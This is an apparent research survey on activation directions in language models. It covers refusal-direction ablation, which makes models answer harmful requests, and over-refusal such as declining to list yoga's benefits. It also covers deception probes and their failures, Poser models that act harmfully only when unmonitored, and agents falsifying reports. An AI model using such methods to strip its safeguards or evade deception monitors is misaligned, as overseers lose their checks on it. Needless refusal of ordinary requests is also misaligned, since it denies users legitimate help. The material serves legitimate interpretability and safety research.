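A difference of means can be computed at any layer and token position, so a model with 32 layers and five positions gives 160 candidates. For refusal, experimenters usually test each candidate on a validation set and keep the one that best suppresses refusal words, provided that it can also induce refusals and barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. This fails if they don't know how the model words its refusals.

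COSMIC compares activations instead of looking for refusing words:

1. Find the 10% of layers where the activations of harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity.
2. Add each candidate to the activations on harmless prompts, and ablate it on harmful ones.
3. Record the mean activations at the chosen layers, with and without the intervention.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score,

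$$\cos(\bar a_{+},\, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a,\, \bar b_{-}),$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the mean activations on harmless and harmful prompts, $+$ marks addition and $-$ marks ablation. A good candidate makes harmless prompts look harmful inside the model, and the reverse.

COSMIC does not use the model's replies, but one of its filters uses next-word probabilities, rejecting candidate directions that change them too much on harmless prompts. Other filters reject candidates from the last fifth of the layers and late candidates from the last token, which can alter the activations that COSMIC measures without affecting refusal.

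Over eight models, Siu and colleagues found COSMIC generally competitive with selection based on refusal words. They also instructed six models to refuse everything, which makes the replies useless for selection. When only the validation prompts carried the instruction, ablation suppressed refusal to within 2 percentage points of the earlier results. When the prompts used to compute the candidates carried it too, Qwen2.5-72B answered only 17% of harmful requests after ablation, down from 89%. COSMIC can therefore pick a good direction without reading replies, but only if the candidates include one. For Gemma 2 27B, it chose a direction at layer 0 whose ablation suppressed no refusals, so a direction with a high similarity score still needs a behavioural test.

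Picking the best of 160 candidates inflates the winner's validation score, so the final test needs new prompts. Siu and colleagues used 180 prompts of each kind to compute the candidates, 100 to choose between them and 512 to test the choice. Random controls should go through the same selection, because the best of 160 random directions will score higher than a typical one.

### Checklist for a claimed controlling subspace

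There is no good evidence that a direction controls a behavior unless researchers have intervened on it and compared the effect with that of random directions. If other items on the list are missing, the claim is narrower or less certain.

1. Did the experimenters differentiate the model's own behaviour score, a classifier or nothing at all?
2. How did they choose $k$, and does the conclusion survive with one direction more or fewer?
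3. Do separate halves of the prompts give similar subspaces, with an overlap close to 1 and not merely above $k/d$?
4. Does adding the directions induce the behaviour, and does ablating them suppress it, with incoherent replies counted as failures?
5. Do at least 20 random subspaces of the same dimension do clearly worse after the same search over layers and strengths?
6. Are the interventions equal in total length, or in how much they disturb neutral text?
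7. Do the final test prompts come from sources that played no part in finding the directions, choosing the layer or tuning the strength?
8. How do several capability scores compare with those of the unmodified model?
9. Do two different judges and a hand-checked sample support the same conclusion?
10. Does the claim stay within the models, prompts and kinds of behaviour that the experimenters tested?

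## Is refusal controlled by one direction or several?

The claim that one direction controls refusal can mean that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off, or that it is the only direction that can. The first could be true without the second, since several directions could each work on their own. It may also be that suppressing refusal takes several directions at once. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from failing to distinguish these possibilities.

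### The single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction controls refusal, and later studies test this claim. They computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and kept the best candidate direction for each model. Ablating this direction reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

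Even in the first study, ablating one direction left many refusals in place under some conditions. Arditi and colleagues also tested some of the models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. With this prompt, the ablated model gave harmful answers to 23% of requests at 7 billion parameters and 4% at 70 billion. Without it, the figures were 80% and 63%. The Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, gave harmful answers to 75–84% of requests with or without the prompt. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain the difference.

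Ablation changed scores on most benchmarks only slightly. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five of these models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

One experiment suggests that models use the refusal direction even without intervention. In Qwen 1.8B, a string optimised to prevent refusals also lowered the activations' alignment with this direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length did not. However, the experiment tested only one optimised string in one small model.

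Arditi and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof and note that their directions might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. According to the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they first looked for the individual neurons and attention heads responsible for refusal, but this gave them little insight. They were unsure whether the single-direction result would hold for future models.

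### Directions found by optimisation

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent through the language model. Their method adjusts a direction to reduce three losses:

- The **ablation loss** is low if the model answers harmful requests when the direction is ablated.
- The **addition loss** is low if the model refuses harmless requests when the direction is added.
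- The **retention loss** is low if ablation leaves the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged.

This method computes gradients of the language model's own behaviour, which an RFM does not do. It returns an optimised direction rather than the eigenvectors of an AGOP matrix.

The optimised directions suppressed refusals about as well as differences of means under ablation, and they were better at inducing them. They also did less damage to TruthfulQA scores:

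| Model | Unmodified | Difference of means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The average loss was 5.6 points with the difference of means and 3.1 with the optimised direction. Some of the damage from ablating a difference of means therefore comes from parts of the vector not needed to control refusal.

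#### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for cones of refusal directions. A cone consists of all the weighted sums of $k$ perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. They optimised the cones so that ablating any direction in them would suppress refusal, and tested 256 random directions from each. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the worst directions became less effective as the dimension grew. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones of higher dimension.

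A cone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose later layers read only one unit direction $u$, and a harmful prompt adds $mu$ to the activation. After ablating some other unit direction $r$, the refusal score is

$$u^{\top}\left(mu - rr^{\top}mu\right) = m\left(1-(u^{\top}r)^2\right).$$

Suppose $u$ runs through the middle of a cone with perpendicular edges $b_1,\dots,b_k$, so that $u = (b_1+\dots+b_k)/\sqrt{k}$. Ablating one edge removes $1/k$ of the score, and ablating any other direction in the cone removes more. If losing a fifth of the score is enough to prevent a refusal, this model has a five-dimensional refusal cone even though its score depends on only one direction. The weakest directions would lie at the edges and get weaker as $k$ grows. Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same pattern.

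Wollschläger and colleagues have better evidence for separate mechanisms. They found directions whose ablation suppressed refusals while barely changing the activations' alignment with the difference of means, which could not happen under this one-direction account. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these directions together suppressed refusal more than ablating the difference of means did. However, they optimised all the directions using the same target replies, which came from steering with the difference of means. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

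### RFM eigenvectors in Qwen models

Winninger's July 2026 study is the closest test of AGOP eigenvectors on refusal, although its gradients come from a classifier. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five Qwen models answered with harmful information after ablation. The cone columns use Winninger's reimplementation of the optimisation method, and the cluster column uses separate differences of means for different topics.

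| Model | Unmodified | Difference of means | 1 RFM direction | 3 RFM | 5 RFM | Cone, 1 | Cone, 5 | Clusters, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
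| Qwen 3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 | – | – | 0.12 |

In Qwen 3 8B, no single direction scored above 0.23, but five RFM directions reached 0.73. Random directions had no effect on either the 8B or the 14B model. The 8B model kept its MMLU score, so general damage probably doesn't explain its result. The 14B model lost some of its MMLU score, for reasons Winninger could not explain, and still refused most requests.

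Winninger concludes that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. But the results could also mean that each RFM direction is an inaccurate estimate of one true direction $u$. If there is only one true direction, ablating perpendicular directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ removes a share $\sum_i (u^{\top}v_i)^2$ of the score. If each $v_i$ had a cosine of 0.4 with $u$, ablating one would remove 16% of the score and ablating five would remove 80%. The 14B result is even harder to interpret, because no method found a subspace of any dimension that worked.

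The first eigenvector was clearly the most important, as ablating the others without it was much less effective. When Winninger added the eigenvectors to Qwen 3 8B's activations on harmless prompts, the first made the model refuse. The second did so on some prompts but soon made the output nonsensical, and the third to fifth had no clear effect. Winninger is unsure whether this reflects the geometry of refusal or a mistake in the implementation.

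### Safety refusals and instructed refusals

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* reached a different conclusion in October 2026 using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. It tested one, two, three and five directions on two kinds of refusal. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough. Adding it induced refusals almost as well as adding more directions did, and ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt also told the model to refuse them.

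The researchers also argue that different directions can give similar control, because PCA, SVD and clustering all worked in the Qwen model, and SVD and clustering worked in Llama. The Llama result is weak evidence, because clustering with one cluster is the same as taking a difference of means, and the first singular vector of uncentred differences is often close to that difference.

The other kind of refusal occurs when a prompt tells the model to decline everything, even a question about nuclear fusion. The researchers looked for directions behind these instructed refusals by comparing refusing and helpful replies to the same 200 harmless questions. Even five directions did not control the behaviour. In Llama, adding more directions induced refusals more successfully, up to about three directions, but ablating them suppressed few refusals. In the Qwen model, ablation changed refusals but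 also made many replies incoherent.

The two kinds of refusal seem to differ, since directions for safety refusals had little effect on instructed ones. But the study does not show that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions. The directions for instructed refusal came from the last token of finished replies, where the activation may represent that the model has just refused rather than that it is about to. The safety directions came from prompts, before any reply, so the study compares two extraction methods as well as two kinds of refusal.

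### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, are beyond their abilities or assume the model is human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 refusal categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. The safety categories formed one group, and the categories for missing abilities or information formed another.

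Directions with cosines in this range can still share a large component. If 11 unit vectors all had cosines of 0.5 with one another, each would have a cosine of 0.74 with their average direction. That average direction would account for 55% of their total squared length, and their stable rank would be only 1.8.

Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything. In Gemma, refusals rose to 92–100% on prompts the model should refuse and 93–100% on prompts it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. A direction from requests that treated the model as human produced replies about not being human, while one from incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion. However, comparing refusal rates this close to 100% is not a sensitive test, because a strong enough push could hide differences between the directions.

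Ablation separated the directions more clearly. The table gives the share of refusals on harmful prompts that turned into non-refusals.

| Direction ablated | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mixture of all categories | 81% | 70% | 87% |

The last row still uses a single direction, so more varied prompts improved control without adding dimensions. This supports the idea of a shared component. But Joad and colleagues also write that ablating a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single categories.

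They then used sparse autoencoders to look for the shared component. In each category, the features most associated with refusal could largely reproduce the category's direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. Some of these features appeared in many categories, while others were specific to a particular topic or style of refusal.

#### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as one to translate a sentence that mentions violence. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared it with refusal of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B. The directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at one middle layer. Over-refusal directions varied with the task, whereas a single direction captured 80% of the variation among harmful-refusal directions across tasks.

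Ablating the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, but reduced refusals of harmless requests (over-refusals) only from 55% to 25%. A method that adapted to the task eliminated over-refusals but also cut refusals of harmful requests to 30%. A developer who used either method to make a model less cautious about harmless requests would therefore also weaken its safety.

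The claim that over-refusal occupies more dimensions has less support. Maskey and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in activations, but that count also reflects differences in topic and wording. Their main dataset had only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. They did not test how many directions are needed to control over-refusal.

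### The components behind the effect

Directions with low cosine similarity to each other can still affect a model through the same components. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how refusal vectors affect later layers in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections between its blocks and attention heads, and found that about 8–11% of the connections were enough to reproduce at least 85% of the steering effect.

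In the two smaller models, they compared a difference-of-means vector with vectors from two training methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections each vector relied on overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others, while random sets of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect. Counting directions that look different can therefore overstate the number of refusal mechanisms.

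Cheng and colleagues also tested two parts of attention separately. Attention scores determine which earlier tokens a head reads from, and attention values determine what information it takes from them. Holding the scores at their unsteered levels reduced steering success by an average of 9 percentage points, while doing the same to the values reduced it by 64 points. Steering seems to change mainly the information that heads pass on, and to have little effect on which tokens they read from.

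*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examines the earlier layers, which write the refusal direction into the residual stream. In four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters, removing the direction from the outputs of 28–48% of the earlier attention and feed-forward blocks had 88–101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. Removing it from the remaining blocks had much less effect, although the figure was still 35% in Qwen 3 4B. Many components can thus contribute to one direction, so finding that refusal involves many components does not mean that it involves many directions.

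Siu and colleagues also found that about half of the residual stream's coordinates were enough for steering, and suggest that refusal is partly aligned with individual coordinates. This result is little evidence of such alignment, because the coordinates they kept, 51–54% of the total, held 95% of the direction's squared length. In a random direction with normally distributed coordinates, the largest 55% would hold the same share.

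### Why the studies disagree

Model size alone cannot explain the different results, because Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, while Winninger could not do so in a model with 8 billion. The difference more likely comes from how the newer models answer, or from how researchers find and test the directions.

**Reasoning** is one possible explanation. The Qwen 3 models in Winninger's tests write long chains of thought before answering, unlike the models from 2024. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought disrupts simple steering of refusal in the one model it tested, a reasoning model based on Llama 8B. This may be because the model processes its own reasoning as it continues, which gives it another chance to detect a harmful request. The experiments did not test whether the reasoning caused the refusals.

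*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found similar resistance in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Ablating a direction taken from activations at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and ablating one from the end of the reasoning turned none of them. Ablating a third direction, averaged over the reasoning, removed 88% of refusals but made the output incoherent. These three failures do not rule out a better single direction.

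Two studies tried to suppress refusal in Qwen 3 8B with a single difference-of-means vector and got very different results. Cheng and colleagues reported success on 83% of harmful prompts, while Winninger reported 7%. Cheng and colleagues turned the model's reasoning off and subtracted the vector, whereas Winninger ablated it. The studies also used different prompts and counted success differently. Cheng and colleagues counted replies that bypassed refusal, but Winninger counted only those that contained harmful information. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, so Winninger's result does not establish that Qwen 3 8B needs several directions in general.

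The number of directions found also depends on the judge. A judge that ignored incoherence would have counted the third GPT-OSS-20B direction as a success. Training may matter too, since Labunets found that models trained on more varied refusals depended less on a single direction.

Finally, **inducing refusal may be easier than suppressing it**. Suppose a model refuses whenever any one of five separate signals is strong. Adding one signal would then cause a refusal, but preventing refusals on all prompts would require ablating all five. Joad and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, because each category's direction induced refusals but most of these directions suppressed few. The success of their mixed direction suggests that the signals are not fully separate. Winninger's results fit less well, because the later eigenvectors should have induced refusals on their own if the model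 worked this way.

There is strong evidence that one direction can induce refusals, and that one direction can suppress ordinary safety refusals in many models that answer without reasoning first. Other directions can also control refusal, and different reasons for refusing have partly different representations, but this evidence does not yet show that reasoning models need several directions. A fair test would optimise one direction and then five in the same reasoning model, with equal tuning and the same judges, and measure how well each option suppresses and induces refusals with reasoning on and off.

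## Finding directions for deception when labels are uncertain

A program can spot most refusals from their first few words, but a deceptive answer can read exactly like an honest one. "This car has never been in an accident" could be true, mistaken or deceptive, depending on what the model believes and why it gives that answer. Experimenters therefore can't be sure which of their examples are deceptive, and any mistakes in the labels affect the directions they compute.

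### Error, falsehood, instructed lying and strategic deception

Suppose a model answers questions for a used-car dealer about a car that has had one accident. It could write that the car has had none for four reasons:

- **Error:** the accident is missing from the model's records, so it gives a wrong answer that it has no reason to doubt.
- **Falsehood without deception:** a user asks for a story about a dishonest dealer, and the model writes the dealer's lines.
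- **Instructed lying:** the records show the accident, but the prompt tells the model to deny it.
- **Strategic deception:** the records show the accident and the prompt says only that the car must sell today. The model denies the accident so that the customer will buy.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a lie as a false statement from a model that demonstrably knows the truth. This excludes errors but doesn't require an intention to mislead. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, describes this problem in one benchmark, which counts an answer as a lie even though the model first says where Ankara really is and announces that a deceptive answer will follow. The definition also misses omissions, such as describing a car's new tyres but leaving out that it was in an accident.

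Instructions and role-play make it easy to collect false statements from a model, but it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper, examines MASK, a benchmark of scenarios that pressure models to lie. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent and described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. It almost always stopped role-playing after a single request. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They suspect that this prompt changed what the model believed, in which case its false answers were not lies.

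Labels can also be wrong for simpler reasons. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked a dataset in which a model gives wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects. An automated check disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, although the checker may have made mistakes too.

The effect on a difference of means depends on what the mislabelled examples are. Let $\mu_L$ and $\mu_H$ be the mean activations on real lies and honest answers. If a random share $a$ of the "lies" are honest and a random share $b$ of the "honest" answers are lies, the expected difference is

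$$(1-a-b)(\mu_L-\mu_H).$$

With $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.13$, the vector has 53% of its proper length but still points the right way. If the mislabelled "lies" are role-play with mean $\mu_R$, and the honest labels are correct, the difference becomes

$$(1-a)(\mu_L-\mu_H) + a(\mu_R-\mu_H),$$

which points partly towards role-play. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

### A behaviour score for deception

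A score based on the model's own output avoids the need to label each reply. It requires questions that the model demonstrably answers correctly. Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and for one experiment EleutherAI required five correct answers out of five. The experimenter then adds an incentive to mislead and compares the true answer $t$ with a false answer $f$ that would serve the incentive:

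$$D = \log p(f \mid x) - \log p(t \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt with the incentive. This is the earlier contrast between the log-likelihoods of two replies, and the same correction for length applies.

Suppose the model gives "no accidents" a probability of 0.05 and "one accident" 0.90 when nothing depends on the sale. The log-odds are −2.9. If the pressure to sell changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, $D$ is 0.7, so the incentive has raised the log-odds by 3.6. Comparing $D$ with the neutral log-odds makes it easier to interpret, but subtracting them would not change the gradient, because the neutral run is held fixed.

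The gradient of $D$ can be computed even on prompts where the model answers honestly. If a model deceived in 6% of 500 scenarios, a difference of means would have only 30 deceptive examples, while an AGOP matrix could use all 500 gradients. However, some directions raise $D$ for reasons unrelated to deception.

A model may give a false answer because it is uncertain rather than deceptive. If it gives the true answer a probability of 0.50 and the false one 0.40, it may pass the check for knowledge, but a small disturbance could reverse its answer. Requiring a high probability for the true answer across several phrasings reduces this risk. A second false answer that doesn't serve the incentive, such as "three accidents", is a useful control, because a push that damages the model's recall should make both false answers more likely, whereas a push towards deception should mainly raise the probability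 of "no accidents".

A direction can also raise $D$ by making the model treat the sale as fictional **role-play**. To check for this, the experimenter can steer along the direction on ordinary requests and see whether the model invents characters or scenes.

Negation causes a problem specific to the AGOP matrix. If a car has been in an accident, the deceptive reply is "no" to "Has the car been in an accident?" but "yes" to "Is the car free of accidents?" With equal numbers of both questions, a direction that favours "no" regardless of the question raises $D$ on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half. This direction can still be a leading eigenvector, as with $x_1x_2$. The sign ratio $s$ is 0 for this direction and close to 1 for one that consistently favours the deceptive answer, so it can be used to tell them apart.

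### The truth subspace

Negation also explains why early truth probes failed. Probes trained on statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" often gave wrong results on statements containing "not". In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler traced this to a two-dimensional subspace, which they found in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

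$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P ,$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. (Here the two vectors need not have length one.)

A difference of means over affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, going from false to true changes the activation by $2(t_G - t_P)$, so the projection onto the affirmative direction changes in proportion to

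$$(t_G+t_P)^{\top}(t_G-t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2 .$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, this is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports this reversal in a small Qwen model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. If these two directions have equal length, $\lVert t_P\rVert^2$ is about 2.4 times $\lVert t_G\rVert^2$.

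This ratio matters for methods that use eigenvectors. Over equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, the average outer product of the true-minus-false differences is $4(t_Gt_G^{\top} + t_Pt_P^{\top})$, so the leading eigenvector lies mostly along $t_P$. In Vicidomini's SVD, the leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$. A difference of means over the same pairs would cancel $t_P$ and return $t_G$, so it would give a better truth detector than the top singular vector alone.

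The order of the eigenvectors can differ between experiments, so an experimenter has to check what each one tracks. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) applied an eigenvector method to statements about cities in Llama 2. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the statement would be true without any negation, and the third tracked whether the statement was negated.

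A classifier based on the general direction classified 94% of simple statements correctly, and Bürger and colleagues report 93.8% accuracy on 52 more realistic scenarios in which a model could lie. But truth directions detect false content, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. They also work less well outside short, familiar statements. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found good transfer between short conversations that end with a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones. On 45 well-known facts, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938, close to a full linear probe's 0.989. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the direction's AUROC was 0.638 and the probe's was 0.841.

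The number of truth or deception directions remains unclear. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used iterative nullspace projection and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. These directions help a classifier but may not affect the model's behaviour. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a general direction may exist even if a probe fails on new data, because training may have missed it.

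### Linear probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than false content. They gave the model the same simple factual statements under two prompts, one asking it to pretend to be an honest person and one asking it to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a logistic probe to tell which prompt was present. They left out the end of each statement, so the probe was trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the "largest" or "smallest" that followed. To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's output over its tokens.

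The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. On a role-playing dataset, it reportedly caught 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to falsely flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found the released code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens from all the replies instead of each reply's average score. With the threshold corrected, detection fell to 73.2%.

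Even a 1% false alarm rate is high if deception is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 replies were deceptive, this probe would catch 73 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so about 93% of its alarms would be wrong. The false alarm rate could be higher on honest replies in situations with an incentive to deceive, since the threshold comes from ordinary chat.

#### New kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of probe on ten deception datasets in Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689, and on one part of MASK it was 0.374, worse than guessing. They then trained probes with prompts describing specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. A single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721.

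The prompts used to create the training pairs explained 70.6% of the variation in performance over 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. Probes trained directly on each of the ten datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them. A linear direction can therefore separate examples within almost any one dataset, but it may rely on features specific to that dataset.

Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on models trained to hide something. One model reasoned privately that the user was female and used this when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only replies whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief. The table compares these trained lies with lies induced by a prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

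| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but its threshold no longer worked. It also did badly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so the kind of lie was at least part of the problem. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

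In the July 2026 contest, EleutherAI's team trained more than ten linear probes, mostly using differences of means. When they later ran five of them on a wider collection of datasets, every probe gave significantly reversed results on at least one dataset. Their best detector without access to activations had an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding internal signals raised it to 0.945. Much of the detector's success came from checking facts, which would not help detect a lie about the model's own goals.

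Agents that use tools provide a more realistic test. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified reports by Gemini agents, but the probe caught 56.8% of them at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The probe used activations from a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts. It therefore detected signs of deception in the text and could not have detected Gemini's intentions.

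### Steering spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested both detection and steering of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Half of the experiment used prompts with an instruction to deceive, and the other half used prompts that only gave the model a reason to. Each prompt contained the relevant fact, and a language model judged whether the reply invented something false or left out something important.

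When computed from the replies, the difference-of-means directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. These values are far above chance, but most of each vector's squared length is still unshared. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% balanced accuracy, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous deception.

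For steering, Luikham added the directions at 14 layers. The table gives the average deception score, from 0 to 100, in scenarios without an instruction to deceive.

| Kind | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

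Directions from instructed lying also controlled spontaneous deception, which is encouraging because instructed examples are much easier to collect. They worked better than directions from spontaneous deception for fabrication, but slightly worse for omission. In the few scenarios where the model fabricated without steering, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the replies honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest, so part of the effect is unrelated to deception.

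The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of only 53%. Choosing the token or layer with the highest detection accuracy would therefore have missed the best place to compute a steering vector. The study covers only one model, and the model may have classified the scenarios as artificial.

### Steering vectors from a single example

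If deceptive examples are scarce, an experimenter can optimise a steering vector on one prompt. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes three versions: one raises the probability of a chosen reply, one lowers the probability of a reply, and one does both. The experimenter has to know what the unwanted reply would look like, but doesn't need a prompt that makes the model produce it.

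This method is closely related to the gradient of a behaviour score. The vector starts at zero, and the first optimisation step follows the gradient on that prompt. In an AGOP matrix built from this one gradient, the gradient is also the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. Later steps account for how the gradient changes as the activation moves.

The researchers tested it on a model from Poser, a set of models trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. They optimised each vector on one prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector changed 93.4% of harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it changed 83.4% of harmful choices to harmless ones. An earlier attempt with contrastive vectors, also computed only from prompts with good behaviour, had failed because the model chose harmful actions whether the researchers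 added or subtracted the vector.

However, results varied with the training prompt, and the figures above are for the vector that did best on the test set. Poser's models also learned their behaviour from fine-tuning on fictional scenarios with two possible answers, so it may be a conditioned response instead of a strategy. Optimising vectors separately on many prompts and comparing the subspaces they span would show whether the prompts share a few control directions.

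### What a test of the active subspace method would need

No published study appears to have tested whether AGOP eigenvectors control strategic deception. Beaglehole and colleagues come closest, with RFM classifiers for untruthful statements and demonstrations of steering towards dishonesty. A direct test could use the gradient of $D$ in the following way:

1. Choose facts that the model states correctly and confidently under several neutral phrasings.
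2. Write scenarios that give the model a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so. Pair each with a version that has no such reason and one that is openly fictional.
3. Balance "yes" and "no" answers, compute gradients at the last prompt token and at several other positions, and report the sign ratio of each eigenvector.
4. Add and ablate the subspace in new scenarios, including kinds of deception that played no part in finding it. Judge whole replies, because $D$ does not cover omissions.
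5. Apply the controls from the earlier checklist, and compare the subspace with a difference of means and single-example vectors.
6. Check that ablation leaves the model able to write fiction and answer neutral questions correctly.

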